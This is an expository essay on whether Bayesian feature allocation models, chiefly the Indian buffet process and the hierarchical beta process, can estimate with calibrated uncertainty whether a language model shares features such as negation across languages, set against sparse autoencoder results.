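# Can Bayesian feature allocation models tell us, with calibrated uncertainty, which features a language model shares across contexts?

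## What does it mean for two contexts to share a feature?

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent, usually in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as negation or being in French, that the model represents somewhere in its numbers. A model may use the same feature across many kinds of text, or it may have learned much the same feature separately for different kinds. This matters because an edit or a monitor developed on English text is unlikely to work well on French if the model does the relevant computation differently there.

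The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. It produces a long list of candidate features but doesn't estimate how likely a candidate found in English text is to be the same as one found in French. Bayesian feature allocation models do produce estimates of this sort. In these models, each object can have any number of hidden features, or none, and the analysis gives probabilities for which objects have which features. The best-known example, the Indian buffet process, puts no fixed limit on the number of features. Whether such a model could provide the estimates an SAE lacks depends first on what it means for two features to be the same.

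### Activations, directions and superposition

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer the model computes one vector for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long. That vector is the activation. Its single entries are hard to interpret, since one entry tends to respond to several unrelated things, so most current work looks for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it, is that an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum,

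$$x \approx \sum_j a_j w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature on the token in question. On any given token most of the strengths are zero, which is what "sparse" means here.

The sum can have more terms than the activation has entries. A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can use these as long as few features are active at once, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, on unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Replacing negative readings with zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features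 are active with equal strength, however, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition causes little error when features rarely coincide, but because the directions overlap, a reading along one of them is also affected by any other active features.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Nobody knows the directions in a trained model beforehand. An SAE estimates them by learning to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. The standard form has three parts, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each unit, or latent:

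$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a latent "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the columns together make up the learned dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

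$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of $z$, so it penalises firing, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. Some SAEs, including those that He and colleagues release, count the latents that fire instead of adding up their strengths. Neither version of the loss has a term for languages or any other grouping of the inputs.

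The method works on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. However, the team reported having no rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully capture what the model computes. Researchers often call the latents "features", which obscures the problem at issue here, that latents in the SAE need not match features in the language model one to one.

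### Three claims about negation

English negates a verb with "not", and French puts "ne" and "pas" around it. Someone who asks whether a model shares negation between the two languages could have any of these situations in view:

1. The model uses one direction for negation in both languages.
2. The model uses two directions, one for English and one for French.
3. The model uses one direction, but the SAE has two latents for it, one that fires on English and one that fires on French.

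When an SAE learns duplicate latents, the language model still has a single shared direction. An analyst can't distinguish this case from one in which the model has two directions by looking only at which latents fire on which texts. The analyst can also compare the two latents' decoder columns, which should be the same if the latents are duplicates. But the columns are estimates and may be similar without being equal, so the analyst has to decide how similar they must be to count as the same direction.

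The best evidence on negation shows how awkward this question is. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six open models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They computed a negation direction for each language from 150 pairs of short sentences that differ only in negation, by subtracting the average activation on the affirmative sentences from the average on the negative ones. They then added or subtracted one of these directions while the models processed a sentence to be translated. Adding the English direction turned affirmative translations negative in 48 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the source language, and subtracting it removed negation in 77 to 99 percent. Random directions of the same length had a median success rate of zero for adding negation and at most 8 percent for removing it.

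So the English direction works on French, but the two directions are not the same. Across models and language pairs, the cosine similarity between two languages' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranges from 0.48 to 0.82. By contrast, changing only the language into which a model translates barely changed the direction, with cosines of about 0.99. A value such as 0.64 has more than one possible explanation. If each language's direction is the sum of a common part and a language-specific part, with all the parts perpendicular and their lengths matching across languages, then the cosine equals the common part's share of the squared length, and negation would be 64 percent shared. Two distinct directions that lie fairly close together would give the same cosine, and later layers might well respond to either. Sampling noise in the averages also lowers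 the cosine.

A single large activation entry can also inflate the cosine. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between languages was initially 0.96, which would suggest that they share one direction. Nguyen and colleagues traced this high value to one entry about 2,000 times larger than the median entry. Setting that entry to zero lowered the average to 0.64, and the interventions worked as well as before.

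Negation is also a slightly too favorable example, because it is less of a single unit than the word "not" suggests. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that two open models build a composite representation of a whole negated phrase in English, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. A direction that marks a sentence as negative is therefore only part of how these models process negation.

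### Why an SAE's output leaves the claims open

Nguyen and colleagues also searched published SAEs for single latents that control negation, and found one in layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B. Over 150 negative sentences in each language, it fired 132 times on "not" and 18 times on "cannot" in English, and 150 times on "pas" and 118 times on "ne" in French. They could add or remove negation by steering with the latent's decoder column, which worked at least 91 percent of the time in all four languages.

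Two separate directions could produce this result. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.64, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.91 with each, so a single latent placed there captures 82 percent of the squared length of either one. The SAE has about 16,000 latents to cover everything the model represents at that layer, and merging two close directions may reduce the loss more than giving each its own latent. The finding does not rule out duplicate latents either, because the team ranked latents by how much more strongly they fire on negative than on affirmative English sentences, and interpreted one latent per model. Another latent that fires only on French negation could not have entered the ranking.

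Training does little to prevent duplicate latents. Suppose the model writes negation along a unit direction $w$ with strength $t$ in both English and French. One possible dictionary has a single latent for $w$. Another has two latents with the same decoder column $w$, and encoders that make one fire only in English and the other only in French. Under both dictionaries, exactly one of these latents fires on a negated sentence, the reconstruction contains $t\,w$, and the penalty is $\lambda t$, so the loss is the same. It is also the same if the penalty counts active latents instead of adding their strengths. The duplicate occupies a latent that could have represented another feature, but large SAEs can have many unused latents. In the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 65 percent of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

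In practice, one direction can take up two latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that latents that fire very often tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions, and that each pair reconstructs a particular direction. This is probably because a latent cannot go below zero, so a direction that the model uses with both signs needs one latent for each sign.

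One way to look for shared features is to find latents that recur across contexts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*. They searched Gemma 2 for latents associated with starting a translation, under four combinations of source, target and prompt language, and 22 latents passed the search in all four. If a latent switches translation on, doubling its strength should improve the output and setting it to zero should harm it. Only one of the 22 consistently had both effects. The search in Gemma 3 also happened to find 22 recurring latents, and again only one had the expected effects. Some of the others may represent things that the languages share but translation does not need. The experiment is therefore evidence against a shared causal role in translation for most of these latents, but weaker evidence about whether they are shared directions.

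Counting overlap between languages has the same problem. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) took the 32 latents most important to a classifier for a grammatical concept in each language, and found overlaps of up to 50 percent across languages. Negation was one of the few concepts for which results differed between the two models they studied. Nguyen and colleagues read the negation result as weak sharing, which conflicts with their own result. The discrepancy may be due to the studies' different models and layers, but it may also be due to duplicated latents, which an overlap count treats as unshared.

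How much a model shares features across contexts certainly depends on the layer. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and measured how evenly each unit of an SAE-like network fired across them. Units in the middle layers were the most multilingual, and those in early and late layers were more tied to one language, even when the training text contained no English. Sharing may also depend on model size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A claim about sharing therefore has to name the model and the layer. It also has to hold when the SAE is retrained, because Shi and colleagues list instability across seeds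 (the numbers that fix the random starting weights) among the documented failures of these methods.

### From evidence to a calibrated probability

None of the figures above is the probability that a feature is shared. A latent's strength is a coefficient in a sum, and a cosine measures an angle. An overlap of 50 percent describes a population of latents. It does not mean that a particular English latent and a particular French latent have a 50 percent chance of representing the same feature.

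Bayesian statistics gets from evidence to probability by way of a prior and a likelihood. Imagine 100 candidate features that an analyst has found in English text (the numbers are invented). Before looking at any French, the analyst expects 30 percent of them to serve French as well. This is the prior. The analyst then checks whether each candidate's latent fires on suitable French sentences. The likelihood is the probability of that observation under each hypothesis: say 0.9 if the feature is shared, and 0.2 if it is not and the latent fires for some other reason. The posterior is the probability of sharing after the observation. For a latent that fires,

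$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66.$$

For a latent that stays silent the same calculation gives 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05.

A method is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the statements to which it gives probability $p$ are true. If the analyst's assumptions are correct, 27 of the 30 shared features fire, and so do 14 of the 70 unshared ones. That makes 41 latents with a posterior of 0.66, of which 27, or 66 percent, are shared, so the posterior is calibrated. Comparing it with two other ways of scoring the same 100 candidates shows that it is not the only calibrated answer.

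| Method | Probability of sharing | In fact shared | Correct yes-or-no answers | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.30 for all 100 | 30 of 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Posterior | 0.66 for 41; 0.05 for 59 | 27 of 41; 3 of 59 | 83 | Yes |
| Overconfident | 0.99 for 41; 0.01 for 59 | 27 of 41; 3 of 59 | 83 | No |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers when any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. The overconfident method is exactly as accurate as the posterior because it sorts the candidates into yes and no in the same way. Confidence is the probability a method assigns to its answers, whether or not they are correct. The overconfident method's confidence averages 99 percent, but only 83 percent of its answers are correct. A good method must be calibrated and also tell candidates apart, which the prior alone can't do even though it is perfectly calibrated.

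Calibration depends on the assumptions. If unshared latents fire on French 60 percent of the time instead of the assumed 20, then 69 latents fire and only 27 of them (39 percent) are shared, but the formula still gives 0.66. Such errors are easy to make with SAEs. An analyst who gave each of the 22 recurring latents in Gemma 2 a 0.9 probability of having a consistent effect on translation would have expected about 20 to have such an effect, but only one did.

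Any method for deciding whether contexts share features therefore has to give a probability that they share a given feature. Those probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that contexts given an 80% probability of sharing a feature do share it about 80% of the time. An SAE does not give such a probability. A Bayesian feature allocation model does, because its output is a posterior, but that posterior can be precise and still miscalibrated if the model describes the activations wrongly.

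## How does the Indian buffet process assign overlapping features?

A feature allocation model needs a prior that gives a probability to every possible pattern of which objects have which features, including overlaps. The most widely used prior is the Indian buffet process (IBP). For a language model, the natural objects are tokens, each with its activation at one layer.

### Clusters and features

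Clustering, a simpler and better-known problem than feature allocation, puts each object in exactly one group. The standard prior for it, the Chinese restaurant process, seats customers one at a time in a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Customer $i$ joins a table where $m$ people already sit with probability $m/(i-1+\alpha)$, and starts a new table with probability $\alpha/(i-1+\alpha)$. The process sets no limit on the number of groups, but it doesn't let them overlap.

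That restriction is a poor fit for language. A token in a French contract may be French, legal and negative at once, and a clustering would need a separate group for every such combination. The group for negated French would have no more in common with negated English than with any other group, so the clustering could not show whether the two languages share negation.

In *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, Griffiths and Ghahramani tested a model with an IBP prior on 100 photographs, each containing any combination of four objects: a banknote, a stone handaxe, a mobile phone and a Klein bottle. A clustering would need 16 groups to cover the combinations, but their model inferred about seven features. The four most common features matched the four objects perfectly, although three marked an object's absence and only one marked an object's presence. The less common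 features captured slight differences in the objects' positions. So even in an easy case, the inferred features need not be the ones an analyst had in mind.

*Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes* (Broderick, Pitman and Jordan, 2013) defines a feature allocation as a collection of non-empty subsets of the objects, with one subset per feature and no object in infinitely many of them. Its example for six objects is {2,3}, {2,4,6}, {3}, {3}, so object 2 has two features, object 3 has three, and objects 1 and 5 have none. The subset {3} appears twice because two different features can occur on exactly the same objects. A clustering is the special case in which every object belongs to exactly one subset.

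### From a finite matrix to a buffet

A binary matrix $Z$ can hold a feature allocation. It has a row for each token and a column for each feature, and $z_{ik}$ is 1 if token $i$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. The strengths of the features go into a second matrix, which has a prior of its own. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, derive the IBP by starting with $K$ columns and letting $K$ grow. In the finite model, each feature has an unknown probability $\pi_k$ of occurring on a token:

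$$\pi_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha/K,\ 1), \qquad z_{ik} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_k).$$

This beta distribution, which is over numbers between 0 and 1, has mean $\alpha/(K+\alpha)$. With $K$ columns, a token therefore has $K\alpha/(K+\alpha)$ features on average, which is always less than $\alpha$ and close to it when $K$ is large.

Now suppose that $i-1$ tokens already have their features, and that $m_k$ of them have feature $k$. Observing these successes and failures turns the beta distribution into $\mathrm{Beta}(m_k + \alpha/K,\ i - m_k)$, so the probability that token $i$ also has the feature is

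$$\frac{m_k + \alpha/K}{i + \alpha/K}.$$

As $K$ grows, this tends to $m_k/i$ for any feature that some earlier token has. For a feature that no earlier token has, it tends to zero, but the number of such features grows at the same rate. The number of them that token $i$ picks up tends to a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha/i$. (A Poisson distribution describes the count of many independent events that are each improbable.)

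These two limits fully define the IBP, and the restaurant story restates them. Customers, who represent tokens, walk in turn along a buffet with infinitely many dishes, which represent features. The first customer takes a Poisson($\alpha$) number of dishes. Customer $i$ takes each previously tried dish $k$ with probability $m_k/i$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then takes a Poisson($\alpha/i$) number of new dishes. Features that more tokens already have are therefore more likely to be assigned to the next token, and new features appear at a falling rate.

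Multiplying the probabilities of all these choices gives the probability of an allocation. If $N$ tokens have $K_+$ features between them, it is

$$P([Z]) = \frac{\alpha^{K_+}}{\prod_h K_h!}\; e^{-\alpha H_N} \prod_{k=1}^{K_+} \frac{(N-m_k)!\,(m_k-1)!}{N!}.$$

The brackets around $Z$ mean that the order of the columns does not matter. $H_N$ is the $N$th harmonic number, $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. $K_h$ counts the features that share a particular column of zeros and ones, so the first denominator equals 1 unless some columns are identical.

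### Three tokens by hand

Take $\alpha = 1$ and three tokens with the following features.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The buffet produces this matrix in three steps:

- Token 1 takes two new features, with probability $e^{-1}/2 \approx 0.184$.
- Token 2 takes A (1/2), leaves B (1/2) and adds one new feature ($e^{-1/2}/2 \approx 0.303$), which makes 0.076.
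- Token 3 takes A (2/3), leaves B (2/3), takes C (1/3) and adds nothing new ($e^{-1/3} \approx 0.717$), which makes 0.106.

The product is 0.00148. Token 1 could have received A and B in either order, so the allocation has twice this probability, 0.00296. The formula gives the same value. The factors for A, B and C are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, so the probability is $e^{-11/6}/54$, or 0.00296.

Serving the tokens in the opposite order changes every step but not the final probability. Token 3 would take two new features (0.184), token 2 would take both of them and nothing else (0.152), and token 1 would take A, leave C and add B (0.053). Doubling the product gives 0.00296 again. Statisticians call a distribution exchangeable if, as here, relabelling the objects does not change any probability.

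The example also shows how $\alpha$ affects the prior odds of sharing. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 each had a separate feature instead of sharing C. That replaces one factor of $\alpha/6$ with two factors of $\alpha/3$, so the odds in favour of one shared feature are $1.5/\alpha$. A shared feature is more probable by 3 to 2 when $\alpha = 1$, but less probable by about 43 to 1 when $\alpha = 64$, because when each token has many features, many of them can be private to that token.

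With more data, the comparison reverses sharply. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are negated English and 100 are negated French, and keep $\alpha$ at 64. By the same formula, one negation feature on all 200 tokens is more probable than two separate features by a factor of more than $10^{63}$. Most of this factor arises because the prior contains no information about which tokens are French, not because of the preference for one latent over two duplicates that an SAE's loss lacks. There are about $10^{59}$ ways to choose which 100 of the 200 tokens belong to which feature, and the two-feature allocation is only one of them. An analyst who used the plain IBP to ask whether languages share negation would therefore start with an enormous bias towards yes.

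### The beta process and its update

The buffet description omits the probabilities $\pi_k$ because the derivation averages over them, but they are still useful as the long-run frequencies of the features. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that for any infinitely exchangeable sequence there is a hidden random object, given which the items in the sequence are independent. Thibaux and Jordan (2007), in *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, showed that for the IBP this object is the beta process, a random collection of infinitely many features, each with a label and a probability. For a language model, the label would be a direction in activation space. Given the collection, each token has each feature independently, with that feature's probability.

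The expected number of features with a probability between $u$ and $u + du$ is

$$\alpha\beta\, u^{-1}(1-u)^{\beta-1}\,du,$$

where the plain IBP has $\beta = 1$. Near $u = 0$ this becomes so large that the total is infinite. Almost all of these features are so rare that no token in a finite sample has them, and the probabilities still add up to $\alpha$ on average, so each token has finitely many features.

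Learning from data is easy when the features are visible. After $n$ tokens, of which $m_k$ have feature $k$, the probability of that feature has the distribution

$$\pi_k \mid Z \sim \mathrm{Beta}(m_k,\ n - m_k + \beta),$$

with mean $m_k/(n+\beta)$. The features that have not yet appeared follow another beta process, with $\beta$ raised to $\beta + n$ and $\alpha$ reduced to $\alpha\beta/(\beta+n)$. A prior that keeps its form in this way is conjugate. With $\beta = 1$, a feature on 3 of 10 tokens has an estimated frequency of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and one on 300 of 1,000 tokens has an estimate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.014. This is the sort of uncertainty that a single trained SAE doesn't supply. But in a language model nobody observes $Z$. The posterior has to cover the allocation as well, and no such neat formula exists for that.

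### What the probability depends on

Apart from the correction for identical columns, the formula for $P([Z])$ depends only on the number of tokens and on how many tokens have each feature. Broderick and colleagues call this kind of function an exchangeable feature probability function. They remove the correction by putting the features in a random order, and show that many exchangeable models still have no such function.

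Their counterexample has two features. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that an object has both, $p_{00}$ that it has neither, and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ that it has only the first or only the second. With two objects, one possible allocation gives object 2 both features and object 1 neither, and another gives each object a different feature. For a fixed order of the features, these allocations have probabilities $p_{11}p_{00}$ and $p_{10}p_{01}$. Each feature occurs once in both allocations, so a function of the counts alone would give them equal probability. The two products are equal only if the features are independent.

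Features in a language model are often dependent. Suppose half of all tokens are French, the rest are Chinese, and the model has a feature for each language. No token then has both features or neither, so $p_{11}p_{00}$ is 0 and $p_{10}p_{01}$ is 1/4, but the IBP gives the two allocations the same probability. The IBP treats features as independent given their frequencies, and dependence like this can split or distort the features that an IBP model recovers.

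Broderick and colleagues also describe the wider class, using a "feature paintbox". Each feature covers some region of the interval from 0 to 1, and each object gets a random point in the interval and has every feature whose region contains that point. Regions can coincide or be disjoint, so a paintbox can represent features that go together and features that exclude each other. Every exchangeable feature allocation has such a paintbox, provided that no object has a combination of features all to itself. A paintbox is harder to use in practice than the IBP, because it has to specify all the overlaps, whereas the IBP needs only a frequency for each feature.

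### Do the numbers fit a sparse autoencoder?

The single parameter $\alpha$ controls both the number of features per token and the total number of distinct features. The first token has a Poisson($\alpha$) number of features and, because tokens are exchangeable, so does every other token. Token $i$ adds $\alpha/i$ new features on average, so the expected total after $N$ tokens is $\alpha H_N$, or roughly $\alpha \ln N$.

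An SAE with 16,384 latents, about the size of the one in which Nguyen and colleagues found a negation latent, might have 64 latents fire on an average token. Setting $\alpha = 64$ gives an expected total of $64 \times 14.39$, or about 921, features after a million tokens. The total has a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of only 30, so a total of 16,384 is extremely unlikely. Raising $\alpha$ until the expected total reached 16,384 would require an average of about 1,138 active features per token. The SAE's designers choose its size, so 16,384 is not an estimate of how many features the language model has. But if most of those latents fire at some point in the million tokens, the plain IBP cannot describe how they fire.

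Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, removed the link with a second parameter, the same $\beta$ as in the beta process. Customer $i$ now takes an existing dish with probability $m_k/(\beta+i-1)$ and a Poisson($\alpha\beta/(\beta+i-1)$) number of new ones. Each token still has $\alpha$ features on average, but the expected total becomes

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\beta}{\beta+i-1}.$$

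The total number of features rises with $\beta$, from $\alpha$ as $\beta$ approaches 0 and all tokens have the same features, to $N\alpha$ as $\beta$ goes to infinity and no two tokens share any. With $\alpha = 64$ and a million tokens, $\beta = 24$ gives 16,371 features, almost exactly the size of the dictionary.

A power law offers another way to reach the same total. Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, add a third parameter $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, and reduce the probability of taking an existing dish to $(m_k-\sigma)/(\beta+i-1)$. The number of new dishes for customer $i$ has mean

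$$\alpha\,\frac{\Gamma(1+\beta)\,\Gamma(i-1+\beta+\sigma)}{\Gamma(i+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+\sigma)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The total then grows in proportion to $N^\sigma$ instead of $\ln N$, and the share of features that occur on exactly $m$ tokens falls off as $m^{-1-\sigma}$, which leaves a long tail of rare ones. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 64$, a $\sigma$ of about 0.31 brings the total to the size of the dictionary.

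Both extensions remove the mismatch, but they imply very different amounts of sharing. A second token has any given feature of the first with probability $(1-\sigma)/(1+\beta)$, which gives the following figures for $\alpha = 64$.

| Version | Expected features in a million tokens | Features that two tokens share, on average | Features on more than half of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 921 | 32 | 44 |
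| Two parameters, $\beta = 24$ | 16,371 | 2.6 | practically none |
| Power law, $\beta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.31$ | about 16,400 | 22 | 27 |

We could tell which version is right from the average number of latents that two tokens share, but not from dictionary size alone. This average is easy to measure because it equals the sum of the latents' squared firing rates.

The contrast is greater for larger SAEs. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million latents fired at least once in ten million tokens, and fewer than 300 fired on an average token. At 300 latents per token, the plain IBP gives an expected total of about 5,000. The two-parameter version reaches 12 million only with $\beta$ above 5,000, and two tokens would then share 0.06 features on average. A single latent that fires on a quarter of all tokens would by itself raise the average above that, and Sun and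 colleagues found that SAEs do contain latents that fire very often. With $\beta = 1$, the power-law version reaches the same total at a $\sigma$ of about 0.62, and two tokens share about 57 features. The power-law version is clearly the better starting point for dictionaries of this size.

Teh and Görür found similar evidence when they fitted both versions to the documents in each of 20 internet newsgroups, treating documents as objects and words as features. Without the power law, the best value of $\beta$ averaged 25.9, because only a large $\beta$ could accommodate so many words that occur in few documents. With it, $\beta$ fell to 4.1 and $\sigma$ was 0.47, and the fitted model matched the growth of the vocabulary much better. The power law made little difference when they used the models to assign test documents to newsgroups. Accuracy rose from 78.7 to 79.9 percent with a fifth of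 the documents for training, and stayed at 85.5 percent with three fifths. A prior can therefore get feature frequencies badly wrong and still classify objects well, but the probabilities that features are shared depend more directly on those frequencies.

### Changing the number of features

The extra parameters don't change the distribution of the number of features per token, which is still Poisson. With a mean of 64, its standard deviation is 8, and about 95 percent of tokens would have between 48 and 80 features. Some SAEs keep exactly the same number of latents active on every token, and in others the number may vary much more than this. Doshi-Velez and Williamson (2015), in *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes*, explain why the count stays Poisson. As long as each column is decided independently, the number of ones in a row is a sum of many independent events, and with infinitely many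 columns the sum is Poisson whatever the frequencies are.

The restricted IBP starts with the same coin flips but conditions on each token's total number of features, which can be fixed or follow any distribution the analyst chooses. The columns are then no longer independent. If every token has exactly 64 features and 64 have already appeared in a token's row, the remaining entries must be zero. The underlying probabilities also become impossible to determine, even with unlimited data. Suppose that each token has exactly one of two features, with odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ of 0.1 and 0.2. The second feature then occurs twice as often as the first, and odds of 0.2 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same distribution of data. An analyst can still learn how often each feature occurs on tokens, but not the probability it would have without the restriction.

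It is also easy to break exchangeability by accident when simulating the restricted process. Doshi-Velez and Williamson show that this happens if the simulation runs the buffet, discards customers with the wrong number of dishes, and stops counting them towards each dish's popularity. The discarded customers have to stay in the counts. If they are left out, with one dish per customer and $\alpha = 1$, the probability that the second customer copies the first and the third tries a new dish is 2/21. The probability that the second tries a new dish and the third copies the first is 1/8, but exchangeability requires the two probabilities to be equal.

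The IBP also assumes that new features never stop appearing. A trained network has a fixed number of weights, so a finite number of features may be more natural. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) draws the total number of features from a Poisson distribution with mean $\gamma$, and each feature's frequency from an ordinary beta distribution. The expected number seen so far rises with the data and levels off at $\gamma$. For the SAE with 16,384 latents, one could set $\gamma = 16{,}384$ and use a $\mathrm{Beta}(1, 255)$ distribution, whose mean is 1/256. Each token then has 64 features on average, and a million tokens reveal all but about four features. This choice also has a weakness, since two tokens share only half a feature on average. Ohn shows that the two-parameter IBP is a limiting case, in which the number of features becomes infinite while each one becomes rare.

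In every version so far except the restricted IBP, the expected number of new features depends on the parameters and the number of tokens, and on nothing else in the data. If $\alpha$ is fixed at 64 and a million tokens turn out to contain 16,000 features instead of 921, the plain IBP's forecast for the next million doesn't move. Putting a prior on $\alpha$ solves this, and Ghilotti, Camerlenghi and Rigon (2024), in *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models*, work out the general theory. They study every model whose probability has the product form

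$$V_{N,K} \prod_{k=1}^{K} W_{m_k}\, U_{N-m_k},$$

where $V$, $W$ and $U$ are sets of non-negative weights. An earlier theorem by Battiston and colleagues establishes that, apart from some limiting cases, there are only two ways to build such a model. One is to average IBPs over different values of $\alpha$, and the other is to average finite beta-Bernoulli models over different numbers of columns. Averaging over $\alpha$ makes the forecast depend on the number of features seen so far. Averaging over the number of columns can do the same, but it does not in Ohn's process, which is a finite construction with a Poisson number of columns. In that case the number of features still unseen is independent of the number already seen. Ghilotti and colleagues use such mixtures to estimate how many plant species a survey has missed, which is much like asking how many features a sample of text has failed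 to reveal.

### Changing how features and tokens relate

In a standard model, the assumption most relevant to duplicates is that each feature's label is drawn independently from one distribution. If labels are directions, the prior neither encourages nor discourages two features that point almost the same way. Beraha, Camerlenghi and Ghilotti drop this assumption in *Extended feature allocation models* and model labels and frequencies together. One of their priors lets labels cluster, and they apply it to genetic variants in patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Another makes labels repel each other, and they use it to infer the positions of unseen trees in a forest, since two trees can't stand in the same spot.

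A repelling prior on directions would make a dictionary with two copies of one negation feature less probable. It would do the same to a dictionary with two separate features whose directions happen to lie close together. The directions for English and French negation are similar but not identical, so the strength of the repulsion could determine whether the analysis finds one shared feature or two. The method also isn't ready for this use, because Beraha and colleagues developed it for features that the analyst observes directly and mention hidden features only as a promising extension.

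Features may also form a hierarchy, with a broad feature such as negation above narrower kinds. Beta diffusion trees model this hierarchy. Each object starts as a particle at the root of a tree and moves down the branches, and it can leave copies of itself that follow other branches. The object has a feature for every leaf that it or one of its copies reaches. Features whose leaves share a long path from the root tend to have similar directions and occur on the same objects, so the tree also relaxes the assumption that features are independent.

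The last assumption is exchangeability, but tokens come in sequences, and a feature active on one token is often active on the next. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe a Markov version of the IBP for such data, in which each feature has one probability of switching on and another of staying on. They also describe a phylogenetic version for objects with a known family tree, such as languages, in which closely related objects tend to have the same features. This version reduces to the plain IBP if all the branches meet at the root.

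Exchangeability across contexts is the harder problem when comparing English with French. If all tokens are interchangeable, each feature has a single frequency for the whole collection, and the prior cannot represent a feature that is common in one language and absent from the other. This assumption also produced the factor of $10^{59}$ in the negation example. Thibaux and Jordan's hierarchical beta process avoids this problem by giving each context its own frequencies for a shared list of features.

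## How can the model say that some contexts share a feature and others do not?

The two established ways to build contexts into a feature allocation model are the hierarchical beta process and Tetris, a model from genomics that uses a matrix of ones and zeros to record which contexts have which features.

### A common pool of features

In Thibaux and Jordan's hierarchical beta process, a beta process first generates a pool of features, each with a direction and an overall frequency $b_k$. Every context $j$ then gets its own frequency for each feature in the pool, and each token $i$ in that context has the feature with that probability:

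$$\pi_{jk} \mid b_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa_j b_k,\ \kappa_j(1-b_k)\big), \qquad z_{ik} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_{jk}).$$

A context's frequency equals $b_k$ on average, and $\kappa_j$ sets how close to $b_k$ it tends to be. For a feature with an overall frequency of 10 percent, $\kappa = 1{,}000$ means that almost every context has the feature on 8 to 12 percent of its tokens. With $\kappa = 1$, the frequencies cluster near 0 and 1, and 47 percent of contexts would not show the feature at all in 1,000 tokens.

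Contexts can share features only because the pool is a list of distinct directions. If each context instead drew its features from a continuous distribution, tokens within a context could still share features, but no two contexts would draw exactly the same direction. In *Posterior Distributions for Hierarchical Spike and Slab Indian Buffet Processes*, James, Lee and Pandey (2021) give this as the reason for drawing the pool itself from a beta process.

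The hierarchy removes the plain IBP's bias towards sharing, which favoured one shared feature by a factor of more than $10^{63}$ in the negation example. If that example has 500 tokens in each language, 100 of them negated, and $\kappa = 1$ for both languages, the hierarchical version favours two separate features by about 18 to 1. Raising $\kappa$ ties both languages more tightly to the pool, and the model approaches the plain IBP as $\kappa$ goes to infinity. How much the prior favours sharing therefore depends heavily on $\kappa$, which an analyst would have to estimate from many features at once.

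Data from one language also inform the model's predictions about another. Given the 100 negated English tokens and no French data, the model assigns a probability of about 70 percent that the same feature will appear at least once in 500 French tokens.

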